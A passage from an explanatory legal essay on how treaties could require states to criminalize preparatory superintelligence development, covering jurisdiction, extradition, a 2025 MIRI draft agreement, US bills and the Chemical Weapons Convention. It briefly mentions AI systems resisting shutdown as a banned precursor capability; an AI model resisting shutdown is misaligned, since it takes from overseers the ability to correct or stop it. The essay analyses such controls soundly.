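# Treaty duties to criminalize preparatory superintelligence development, and jurisdiction across borders

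## How a treaty turns private conduct into a crime, and which state may prosecute

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and some people want governments to prevent anyone from building it until someone can show it is safe. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including some AI researchers and well-known figures, signed a public statement in favour of prohibiting its development, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If only one country banned the work, developers elsewhere could continue, so plans for a ban tend to include a treaty.

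Treaties bind states. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations court, stated that international law governs relations between independent states. Companies and their engineers, who build most frontier AI, cannot join treaties. International tribunals do try individuals for a few crimes, such as genocide, but developing a technology is not one of them.

A treaty therefore has to regulate laboratories indirectly. Each state promises to pass a criminal statute, called implementing legislation, that binds people directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way. According to the OPCW, the international body that oversees it, member states must adopt laws that forbid individuals and companies to do anything the convention prohibits.

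### From treaty to statute

Countries differ in whether a treaty takes effect in domestic law as soon as it comes into force for them. In the United Kingdom, a treaty changes nothing in domestic law until Parliament passes an act. In the Netherlands, judges can apply a treaty clause directly if its wording is precise enough. The US Constitution counts treaties as part of the law of the land, but American courts will apply a clause directly only if they read it as self-executing, meaning that it needs no legislation from Congress.

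The contrast matters less for criminal law. A penal clause in a treaty normally requires each state to make certain conduct punishable, without setting a sentence or naming a court, and often without specifying what the accused must have known or intended. Most legal systems punish people only under a law that defined the offence and the penalty beforehand, so a Dutch prosecutor needs a statute about as much as a British one does. Direct effect would make more difference to other clauses in an AI treaty. For example, a Dutch judge could perhaps enforce a whistleblower's right to protection before parliament had legislated.

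The OPCW advises its members that the legislative steps they need to take may be "very few or quite extensive", depending on a country's constitution, its existing laws and the size of its chemical industry. The same would presumably hold for AI. A state without large data centres might need only a page or two of legislation, while the United States or China would have to settle definitions that thousands of engineers must follow. Because each state writes its own statute, one treaty produces many slightly different crimes, which becomes a problem when a suspect crosses a border.

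### Punishing conduct before the last step

Preparatory AI development is work that advances towards superintelligence without being the last step. Examples are training runs above a set size, research on better training methods, and gathering chips that no authority monitors. A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

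Scher and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at this stage. Developers can't reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous capabilities, so a limit set just below the expected danger point could easily turn out to be above it. And once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must police its use as well as the training of new systems, which is far more intrusive. A third reason is that the threat of prison deters people only if courts survive to impose it, and advocates of a ban fear that superintelligence could kill everyone. The drawback of acting early is that the law catches more people who would never have done any harm, such as a doctoral student with an idea for cheaper training.

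Criminal law has long punished some conduct before any harm occurs, through inchoate offences. An attempt is a substantial step towards a crime by someone who intends to complete it. A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. Some legal systems also require that one of them act to carry it out. A preparatory offence makes an earlier act, such as possessing certain materials, a crime whether or not anything follows.

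Attempt and conspiracy are poorly suited to prosecuting superintelligence development. Both require intent to commit the final crime, so the prosecutor would have to prove that the accused meant to build superintelligence, and an engineer can say, often truthfully, that she wanted a better coding assistant. A separate offence of training a model above a set size without permission avoids this problem. But it also covers people with innocent aims, so much depends on how well the drafters define the act.

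The choice also affects how far the law reaches abroad, at least in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016) explains that the Supreme Court, in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community*, accepted that attempt, conspiracy and aiding and abetting apply overseas as far as the crime they depend on. A free-standing preparatory offence does not depend on another crime. American courts presume that a statute applies only at home if it does not specify its reach, so Congress would have to state in the statute that a training offence applies abroad.

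### One project in three states

Suppose a company in state A employs an engineer who is a national and resident of state B, and she remotely operates chips hosted in state C. Together, the company and the engineer carry out a training run larger than a treaty allows. This arrangement is ordinary for a software firm, and Scher and colleagues use a version of it to explain why their draft forbids assisting and hosting research as well as conducting it. Which of the three states may make her work a crime?

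Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make its law apply to conduct. It has several recognised grounds, the first of which is territory. A state may punish an act that takes place on its soil, even if the act only begins or ends there. For example, if a man fires across a border and kills someone on the other side, both countries can try him. In the example project, the engineer types her commands in B, the chips carry them out in C, and the managers who ordered the run are in A. Each state can probably treat some part of the offence as committed on its territory, but how easily depends on the wording of the statute. C has the most obvious claim if the statute punishes "operating" chips, and A does if it punishes commissioning a training run.

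A state may also apply its criminal law to its own nationals wherever they act. For example, it may try a citizen at home for a bribe she paid abroad. Nationality therefore gives B a second basis for jurisdiction over the engineer, which would remain even if she moved to a country with no AI law.

Effects jurisdiction is more contentious, because a state claims the power to regulate conduct abroad based on its consequences at home. The standard example is a cartel of foreign firms that meets overseas and raises prices for domestic buyers. American courts have applied antitrust law to such cartels, and Britain passed a statute in 1980 partly to limit the effect of those rulings. Effects jurisdiction fits preparatory offences poorly. A finished superintelligence would have consequences everywhere, but a training run that stops short of one may have had none that a prosecutor could point to,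 apart from a higher risk.

The protective principle lets a state punish foreigners for acts abroad against its security or basic functions, such as printing its currency, even if no damage has yet occurred. *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (Doyle, 2010) lists crimes against government employees or property among those the United States most often prosecutes overseas. A government that believed the warnings about superintelligence could argue that the principle covers development abroad. But any other government could argue the same about any laboratory in the world, and states would probably resist so broad a reading unless they had agreed to it beforehand.

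The last basis is universal jurisdiction, which lets a state try certain crimes regardless of who committed them or where. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that studies and codifies international law, describes it in *The obligation to extradite or prosecute (aut dedere aut judicare)* (2014) as covering crimes committed abroad when neither the suspects nor the victims are nationals of the prosecuting state and its own interests have not been harmed. For example, a state that has joined the torture convention must be able to try a foreign torture suspect who turns up on its territory. No customary rule gives states this power over AI development. A treaty could create it among its members, but a state outside the treaty might still object if they tried one of its citizens.

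### The *Lotus* judgment

The classic case on whether a state needs permission under international law to prosecute conduct outside its territory arose from a collision at sea. Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas north of Cape Sigri, on Lesbos, killing eight Turkish nationals. The *Lotus* went on to Constantinople. Three days after the collision, the Turkish authorities asked its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court convicted Demons and the captain of the Turkish ship of manslaughter, and sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France protested, and the two governments agreed to ask the Permanent Court of International Justice whether Turkey had violated international law by prosecuting him.

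France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law entitling it to try a Frenchman for something he did aboard a French ship. Turkey replied that it could try him unless a rule forbade it. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The majority reasoned that states make international law by their own consent, so restrictions on their independence cannot be presumed. It found no general rule against applying national law to people and acts abroad, and held that states had "a wide measure of discretion" to do so except where a specific rule prohibited it.

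Under the same judgment, a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty allows it. This rule limits enforcement jurisdiction, the power to arrest, search and try, which normally stops at the border. Turkey could arrest Demons because he had gone ashore in Turkey. If the *Lotus* had returned to a French port, Turkish law could still have applied to him, but Turkish police could not have arrested him there.

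How far the broad passage still holds is debatable. The court did not strictly need it, because it also found that the deaths had occurred on the *Boz-Kourt*, which it treated as equivalent to Turkish territory. It found too that many countries regard an offence as committed at home if one of its elements, especially its effects, took place there. Altamira, one of the dissenting judges, thought that any exception to territorial and national jurisdiction had to rest on a treaty or on custom. In a 2002 case, three judges of the International Court of Justice, the older court's successor, wrote that other tendencies had since overtaken the passage's era. States reversed the result for collisions in a 1958 treaty, under which only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state may now prosecute.

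For an AI treaty, the disagreement matters mostly when a state involved has not joined. If A, B and C are all members, they have consented to one another's prosecutions, so it does not matter whether the 1927 *Lotus* judgment was right. If C has stayed out, the members would be relying on the *Lotus* freedom, or on one of the recognised grounds of jurisdiction, against a government that could fairly object that it never consented.

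### Extradition, and the duty to extradite or prosecute

Suppose A has passed its law and wants to try the engineer, who is in B. According to the Congressional Research Service, A's police may not arrest her or investigate in B without B's consent, and if they try, they risk diplomatic protests, claims for reparations and prosecution. American courts cannot ordinarily order a foreign national in a foreign country to testify. For evidence, states rely on mutual legal assistance treaties, under which one government searches premises or questions witnesses for another. The United States had more than seventy of these treaties in force in 2016. A would need one with C as well as B, because the records of the training run are in C.

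To get the engineer herself, A must ask for extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect by one state to another for trial. This generally takes a treaty too, and the United States had one with roughly two thirds of the world's countries. Even with a treaty in place there are several ways to fail:

- B has no AI offence of its own. Most extradition arrangements require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both states. Some states apply the same test before they try their own nationals for acts abroad.
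- B does not surrender its own nationals.
- The treaty between A and B is an old one that lists the extraditable offences by name, and nobody thought of training runs when they drew up the list.
- B accepts extradition only for crimes on the requesting state's territory, as the United States itself did in its treaties before 1960, and it considers that the engineer acted in B.

A suspect can also move to a country that has no interest in the case. Treaties can address this by requiring the state where the suspect is to either extradite or prosecute her. The International Law Commission traces this duty back at least to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who wrote "punish" rather than "prosecute". The modern form uses "prosecute" because the accused may turn out to be innocent.

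The commission describes two main designs. The first, which dates from a 1929 convention against counterfeiting, gives priority to extradition, and the duty to prosecute arises only when a state refuses a request. This suits governments that will not surrender their nationals, but if no state requests extradition, no state has to prosecute. The second comes from the 1970 Hague convention on aircraft hijacking. A state that finds a suspect on its territory and does not extradite her must submit the case to its own prosecutors "without exception whatsoever", wherever the offence took place. About three quarters of the conventions drafted since 1970 that contain a duty to extradite or prosecute follow this Hague formula. They usually also require states to make the conduct a crime, establish jurisdiction over it, secure the suspect and hold a first inquiry, and treat the offence as extraditable.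 Without these duties, the formula would have little effect. Between members, they deal with most of the failures listed above. If B still refuses to surrender its nationals, it must submit the engineer's case to its own prosecutors.

Some treaties on grave crimes impose a narrower duty to prosecute. The Genocide Convention of 1948 obliges only the state where the genocide took place to try suspects, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2007. If an AI treaty had a similar clause, an engineer could leave the country where she committed the crime, and no other state would be obliged to try her.

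The Hague formula does not guarantee a trial either. It requires a state to submit the case to its prosecutors, who decide on the evidence as they would for any other serious offence. A reluctant government could submit a case without seriously pursuing it, but doing nothing is harder to defend. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom many victims accused of torture, lived in Senegal from 1990. Senegal had joined the torture convention in the 1980s but did not pass the law its courts needed until 2007. Belgium, which wanted to try Habré, sued Senegal. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that the convention makes prosecution an obligation and extradition an option, and that a state which breaches the obligation commits a wrongful act. The court also found that Senegal's delay in legislating had interfered with its other duties, including the duty to open an inquiry as soon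 as the authorities had reason to suspect him. A special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016.

### Six questions for each case

Any treaty or statute meant to govern private conduct across borders must settle the same questions, so asking them of each regime makes comparison easier.

1. What conduct does it forbid? "Developing" a thing is vaguer than making, buying or hosting it.
2. How early does the crime begin? The law may wait for the finished thing, or act at the attempt, the agreement or some named earlier step.
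3. What mental state must the prosecutor prove? Intent is the hardest to show. Knowledge, recklessness and negligence are progressively easier.
4. Which persons are liable? In the example project the candidates are the company, its managers, the engineer and whoever hosts the chips, and some legal systems do not hold companies criminally liable at all.
5. Which places does it cover? This is the matter of jurisdiction, including whether the state has a duty to prosecute or merely a right.
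6. What happens when a state does not comply, either by never passing the law or by never using it?

A bill now before the United States Congress would make it a crime to take certain steps toward superintelligence, as well as to build it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it is still in committee. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a permanent ban on developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, from the Spanish technology site Teknofilo, adds that the bill would ban certain precursor capabilities, including resisting shutdown and substantially speeding up AI research, and would pause work on models whose training took at least 10^25 operations.

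Prosecutors would have to prove recklessness, but not that anyone wanted superintelligence. Decision-makers in authorised companies and outsiders who recklessly break the rules would face up to twenty years in prison. Other staff would face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, so an engineer like the one in the example might lose her career but avoid prison. The bill's ban on superintelligence development applies to the United States. Congress cannot oblige B or C to pass a matching law, and the bill calls for international agreements to cover the rest of the world.

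## The 2025 draft agreement against superintelligence

An agreement of the kind that bill calls for already exists in draft. Scher and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published it in November 2025 and again in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. Its fifteen articles would set up a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which might take decades. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would supervise the technical body that coordinates inspections. Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an illustration for negotiators and admit that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

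Most of the draft agreement covers finding, counting and inspecting computer chips. Only a few sentences, spread over several articles, concern company directors or engineers. These sentences leave much unspecified, even though the draft is based on the view that human extinction is likely without such an agreement.

### What the draft forbids, and how early

Under Article I, a state may not develop or deploy superintelligence or seek to do so, and it must prevent anyone else from doing so "within their borders and jurisdictions". It must also not engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". The article limits this second ban to activities that the agreement describes, so the later articles determine what it covers. Without that limit, the phrase would be too vague for a criminal court to apply easily, since a good machine learning textbook might materially advance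 the field.

The definition of superintelligence is no easier to use in court. It means an AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No prosecutor could prove that about a system nobody has finished, and nobody would want to test a finished one. The working limits are therefore on training runs, in Article IV:

- Above 10^24 operations, the state must ban the run.
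- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the state must report the run to the technical body before it starts and disclose the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, nobody needs permission.

A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Developers have already released the weights (learned parameters) of many such models, so governments cannot stop people from running them, but they can try to stop large modifications.

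The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24. The American bill would pause work only at ten times that amount. Scher and colleagues defend the 10^24 limit as a buffer against better algorithms, which cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year.

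A limit on operations would mean little if anyone could exceed it in a spare room. Article V therefore obliges states to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The authors chose that number partly by working out how long such a cluster would take to reach each threshold. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and roughly twice as many with 8-bit numbers. They assume 8-bit numbers and chips that run at half their capacity, so the two adjustments cancel out. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second and need about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10^22. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about two years. They give the same calculation for larger clusters:

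| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 (monitored) | Time to 10^24 (banned) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Someone with 16 chips could pass the monitored threshold in a week without anyone noticing, but would have to continue for two years to pass the banned one, which gives the police some time. A company with 10,000 chips could finish a banned run over a weekend. If the law punished only completed runs, prosecutors could usually act only after the model existed. To work against large companies, the law would have to criminalize an earlier step, such as preparing the run or removing chips from a monitored facility.

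Article II also removes the need to prove intent for some projects. If a project exceeds the limits of Article IV and the technical body has not authorised it, it "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An engineer could not then argue in defence that the project was only meant to produce a better coding assistant.

National courts might not accept such a rule in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a homicide conviction because the jury might have thought the law presumed the defendant's intent. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights allowed presumptions against a defendant only within reasonable limits. A separate offence of unauthorised training would be safer, since prosecutors would not have to prove the aim of the training run.

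The presumption applies "for the purposes of this Agreement", so it is in any case a rule between states. It could have serious effects between them because Article XII allows states to use force against activities "aimed at" developing superintelligence. Under the presumption, a state that wants to act needs evidence of an unauthorised run above the limit, but not of the run's purpose.

### Research, and the people who help with it

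Better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, so Article VIII restricts research as well as training. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cut the computation it needs, training methods that would escape monitoring, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted. A division of the technical body sorts the restricted work into controlled research, which may continue under supervision, and prohibited research.

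Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" make it hard for scientists to know when they are breaking the law. The division would answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies, which should help. It can also propose moving the boundary. The head of the technical body can change the boundary or the training thresholds with immediate effect for thirty days, so the content of a national offence could change without a vote in parliament.

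Paragraph 4 forbids parties to help with, encourage or share prohibited research. It names many forms of help, among them paying for the work, hosting or supervising it, teaching or publishing its methods, and supplying controlled chips. The list is long because of arrangements like the example project, where each of the three governments could otherwise claim that the real work happened in one of the other two. With the list, A is responsible for the funding and C for the hosting, while B must prevent the research that the engineer does at her desk.

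The wording does not quite achieve this. Paragraph 4 binds "Parties", meaning states. Paragraph 3 requires states to stop private persons from conducting prohibited research, but renting out a data centre is not obviously conducting research. A sympathetic court could close this gap by reading the two paragraphs together, or by relying on the duty in Article I not to permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence. But a government in C that wanted to do as little as possible would have an excuse to leave its data-centre companies alone.

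Restricting teaching and publishing also raises a constitutional problem, at least in the United States. The paper's precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. American courts have never settled whether this is compatible with freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court. A ban on publishing training methods would probably raise the same question for many more publishers.

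### The penalty clause

Article IX requires each state to create or empower an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and gives them a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Under paragraph 1(b), the agency must also impose penalties "to deter domestic researchers and organizations from conducting restricted research". The penalties must be proportionate to the violation and strong enough to deter, and the state must pass or amend any statutes needed to impose them. The draft has no other clause on punishing individuals.

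The clause does not require the penalties to be criminal. In most countries an agency can fine a company or cancel its licence, but only a court can send someone to prison. A state could therefore comply by imposing only fines, which a company with billions in revenue might treat as a business expense. The draft seems intended to go further, since its commentary allows that penalties may need to be severe and cites the Atomic Energy Act, which punished unauthorised disclosures with imprisonment.

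Letting each state choose its own penalties could also prevent extradition. Extradition treaties generally cover only offences that both countries punish with prison, often for at least a year. If A chose prison and B chose fines, both would comply with the draft, but B could still refuse to surrender the engineer.

A larger gap is that paragraph 1(b) covers only restricted research. A company that trained a huge model with well-known methods would violate the limits in Article IV, but it would not be doing restricted research. Neither would someone who hid a thousand chips in a warehouse. Article IV does oblige states to "ban and prohibit" oversized runs, and most governments would presumably attach some penalty to the ban, but the draft leaves that choice to them. The example project, an oversized training run, may therefore fall outside the only clause that requires penalties.

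Scher and colleagues rely mainly on measures other than punishment. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could track many of them individually. They expect most researchers to want lawful, paid work, and think bans on funding and publication would push dangerous research outside accepted norms. They also propose interviewing former researchers, monitoring where they work, and helping them find other jobs. Their model is a centre that Western governments and Russia set up in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful employment.

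This seems plausible for the typical researcher. It is less reassuring about the few who would continue because they believe in the project, and the paper insists that the world must not allow even one breakout.

The whistleblower rules in Article X could also affect prosecutions. States must prevent retaliation, including criminal actions and imprisonment, against people who report violations in good faith. An engineer who took part in a banned training run and then reported it might argue that nobody could prosecute her for her part. A prosecutor could reply that he was punishing her for taking part, not for reporting it, and the draft doesn't settle the point. Protecting her could be good policy, because a secret project needs many staff who could report it. Competition authorities offer similar protection to the first member of a cartel who confesses.

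A footnote to the commentary goes much further than the article, suggesting that states explore extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". The 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, defines these crimes, and many countries will also try them in their own courts even if they were committed abroad. This extension would give the draft the international reach it otherwise lacks.

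Prosecuting superintelligence development as a crime against humanity under the Rome Statute would be difficult. The statute covers acts such as murder and enslavement committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and training an AI system is not such an attack. An amendment would not apply to the nationals or territory of a member that rejected it, and neither the United States nor China is a member. Few researchers would meet the definition anyway, since most people who try to build such systems claim that humanity will benefit.

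### Suspects who move

Articles IV and VIII oblige a state to control any entity "within its jurisdiction", but the draft does not define that phrase. Since Article I mentions both borders and jurisdictions, the term presumably covers more than territory, perhaps ships or military bases abroad. A broad reading could include nationals living in other countries, but a government that preferred not to prosecute could choose the narrower reading.

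The narrower reading does little harm as long as everyone in the example project stays where they are and A, B and C are all members. But suppose the engineer leaves the company, moves to state D, which has not joined, and starts a new run there on smuggled chips. Smuggling on this scale is realistic, since Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably already been smuggled into China. Neither A nor C has any connection with the new project, and D has no duty to stop it. B could punish her as its national, but the draft does not oblige it to. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires its members to extend their penal laws to their nationals abroad. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) confirms that signatories need not enforce the prohibition on states outside the agreement, and must only assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by others.

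Suppose she finishes the banned run in B and then moves to C, a member. The draft does not require C to arrest her, extradite her or submit her case to its own prosecutors. It also does not require members to make AI offences extraditable or help one another gather evidence for trials. Any ordinary extradition treaty between the states would still apply, with its usual gaps.

Governments do share a great deal of information under the agreement, but it is meant for inspectors and intelligence agencies. The commentary suggests borrowing a rule common among intelligence services that the recipient of a secret may not pass it on without permission from the service that supplied it. Under such a rule, A might know exactly what the engineer did but be unable to prove it in open court.

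The draft leaves these matters out because its main purpose is to show that governments could verify a halt, and because it is meant to be one of several agreements that divide the work. Nuclear weapons have separate treaties for the inspectorate, non-proliferation and limits on arsenals, so a convention on AI crimes could come later.

They also expect almost every state to join, because the United States and China would press others to do so and non-members would lose access to AI chips. If there were no state D, a clause on nationals abroad would matter much less. But they point out that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea joined and then left. One or two such exceptions would give the engineer somewhere to go.

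### Protective Actions and the use of force

The draft relies on pressure, and ultimately force, against states that do not comply. A member that suspects another of tolerating a banned project can demand an explanation, which is due within five days, and then turn to the Executive Council. The Council can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what Article XII calls Protective Actions.

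A Protective Action may be a cyberattack to sabotage development, the seizure of chips, or a military strike on hardware or a facility. The target can be a state or any other actor, whether or not it belongs to the agreement. The acting state needs credible evidence, and the measure must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the state must first try milder steps such as economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, the targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other members agree not to treat an action within these limits as aggression.

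Scher and colleagues base these strikes on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". States disagree about whether it also covers an imminent attack. Few accept that it covers more distant dangers, and most governments would probably see a training run as one of these. Members might argue that they had consented to the strikes in advance, but non-members would not have done so. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

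The paper's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They are good evidence that states carry out such attacks, but the legality of the strikes is disputed. The paper also argues that governments would act anyway if they believed superintelligence was close, so it is better to set out conditions that deter violations and limit abuse.

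The Executive Council reviews each action afterward to guard against abuse. But the Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

The draft includes a procedure for disabling the data centre of an engineer working abroad, but none for requesting her arrest. Visa bans and asset restrictions can target individuals, but she could keep working despite both. A duty to extradite or prosecute would give governments something to demand between a diplomatic complaint and a military strike. It would also make the last-resort condition easier to apply, because a state that refused to do either would show that the milder route had failed.

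### Two earlier drafts

Much of the November text had already appeared in September 2025 as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI that argues for a worldwide halt. The September draft opens with the admission that "we are not well-versed in international law". It would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-seat council that included the five permanent members of the Security Council and decided by majority. The November text replaced this with a two-member council that decides by consensus.

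Other changes affect what an accused person could argue. The September version restricted any improvement in AI capabilities or efficiency, and all research into computer-based forms of AI other than machine learning. The November version is narrower but vaguer, because a researcher must judge whether her improvement is significant.

Under the September version, thirty days of silence from the agency counted as approval of a training run, so a developer who had waited could claim to be authorised. The current version requires signatures from both countries' inspectors. It also drops a proposal to monitor the whereabouts of former researchers and keeps only the monitoring of their employment, which is better for civil liberties but less useful for following people who emigrate.

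The September version uses "shall" for each party's duties, while the November version often uses the present tense, so that a party "does not develop" superintelligence or "enacts or amends" its statutes. Treaty drafters use "shall" to mark a binding duty, and governments that want a non-binding document usually avoid the word. A reluctant state might therefore argue that the November duties are not binding, although phrases such as "agrees to ban" remain. The penalty clause is otherwise nearly the same in both versions.

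An older draft, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has no penalty clause. It proposes that states prohibit AI systems above 10^24 operations, and human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of the computation used. The prohibition also covers possession, which is usually easier to prove than development, so anyone who kept a copy of a large enough model would be an offender.

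Whether a model is large enough would depend on how its training operations are counted. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, although developers now train many models with shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues leave less room for dispute by using the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations.

On enforcement, Miotti asks states to take "appropriate measures", build the infrastructure they need, declare their large concentrations of chips, and negotiate a procedure for outside investigators. States would have to report to the Security Council anyone they suspected of developing highly dangerous AI, and investigate credible threats. Each state would also accept responsibility for regulating developers under its jurisdiction. A government could meet all these duties without imprisoning anyone, and no state would have to act against its own citizens abroad.

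### The American bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is more specific about punishment than any of these drafts. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, its penalties apply to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the bans and pauses, so people can be punished before they complete a violation. Sanders's office compares the maximum sentence of twenty years in prison with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

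Companies face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

Accounts of the bill differ on how it defines superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion is close to the MIRI definition. MeriTalk, citing a summary of the bill, includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some current products already meet that wording, so the choice of definition would decide whether the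 law applied to a future technology or to companies' existing business.

Abroad, the sponsors rely on policy. The United States would seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls. If the example project's company were American, a court could dissolve it. The engineer in B would be much harder to reach, because B would have no matching offence and American courts might not apply the statute abroad unless it explicitly covered conduct there. American courts also could not dissolve a company chartered abroad, which might encourage firms to move before they broke the law.

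A researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, whose careers the bill could end, both endorsed it by name. The Los Angeles Times reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-majority Congress, which has struggled to agree even on much weaker rules.

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes one of these weaker proposals, a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. The order would go to the company after it had built the system, so the training runs that lead to such systems would remain lawful.

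### Where governments stand in October 2026

The public statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development would be safe. A year later, no country is known to have enacted one.

The United States has so far preferred voluntary measures. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets developers choose to share new models with the government before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so breaking it would not be a crime.

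The United States and China, which would have to lead any treaty, also have a channel for discussing AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a line for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, the Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments are due to hold their next exchange by November.

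Scher and colleagues outline a path to their agreement that begins with joint declarations and limited disclosure, followed by secure communication lines between American and Chinese officials. The September announcements resemble those early stages. Limits on training and the research ban with its penalty clause would be negotiated only in the third stage.

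## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the duty to punish nationals anywhere

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to punish their nationals for prohibited acts committed abroad, a duty that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft. It has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. It is probably the closest existing model for a treaty against superintelligence, because it bans the development of something that private companies could make from materials with many ordinary uses. To see how well its wording would carry over, suppose that an AI treaty copied it, replacing "chemical weapons" with "superintelligence", and applied to the company in A, the engineer from B and the chips in C.

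### What members promise not to do

Under Article I, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or keep chemical weapons, to transfer them to anyone, or to use them. It also must not engage in military preparations to use them, or assist, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to do something the convention prohibits.

Since the list begins with development, a violation can occur long before a weapon exists, but the convention does not define the word. A chemist who makes a few milligrams of a new nerve agent to see how well it would kill soldiers is clearly developing a weapon. A chemist who studies how such compounds attack the nervous system in order to find an antidote is not, even if her results would help the first chemist. In the copied treaty, the engineer would be developing superintelligence if she and the company wanted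 the training run to produce it. If they only wanted a better model than last year's, the charge would be much harder to sustain. Yet advocates of a ban fear that this kind of improvement will lead to superintelligence.

The ban on military preparations covers an army that trains its troops to fire gas shells before it owns any. It would not cover the example project, which involves no army. An AI treaty would have to name its own preparatory steps, such as collecting unmonitored chips.

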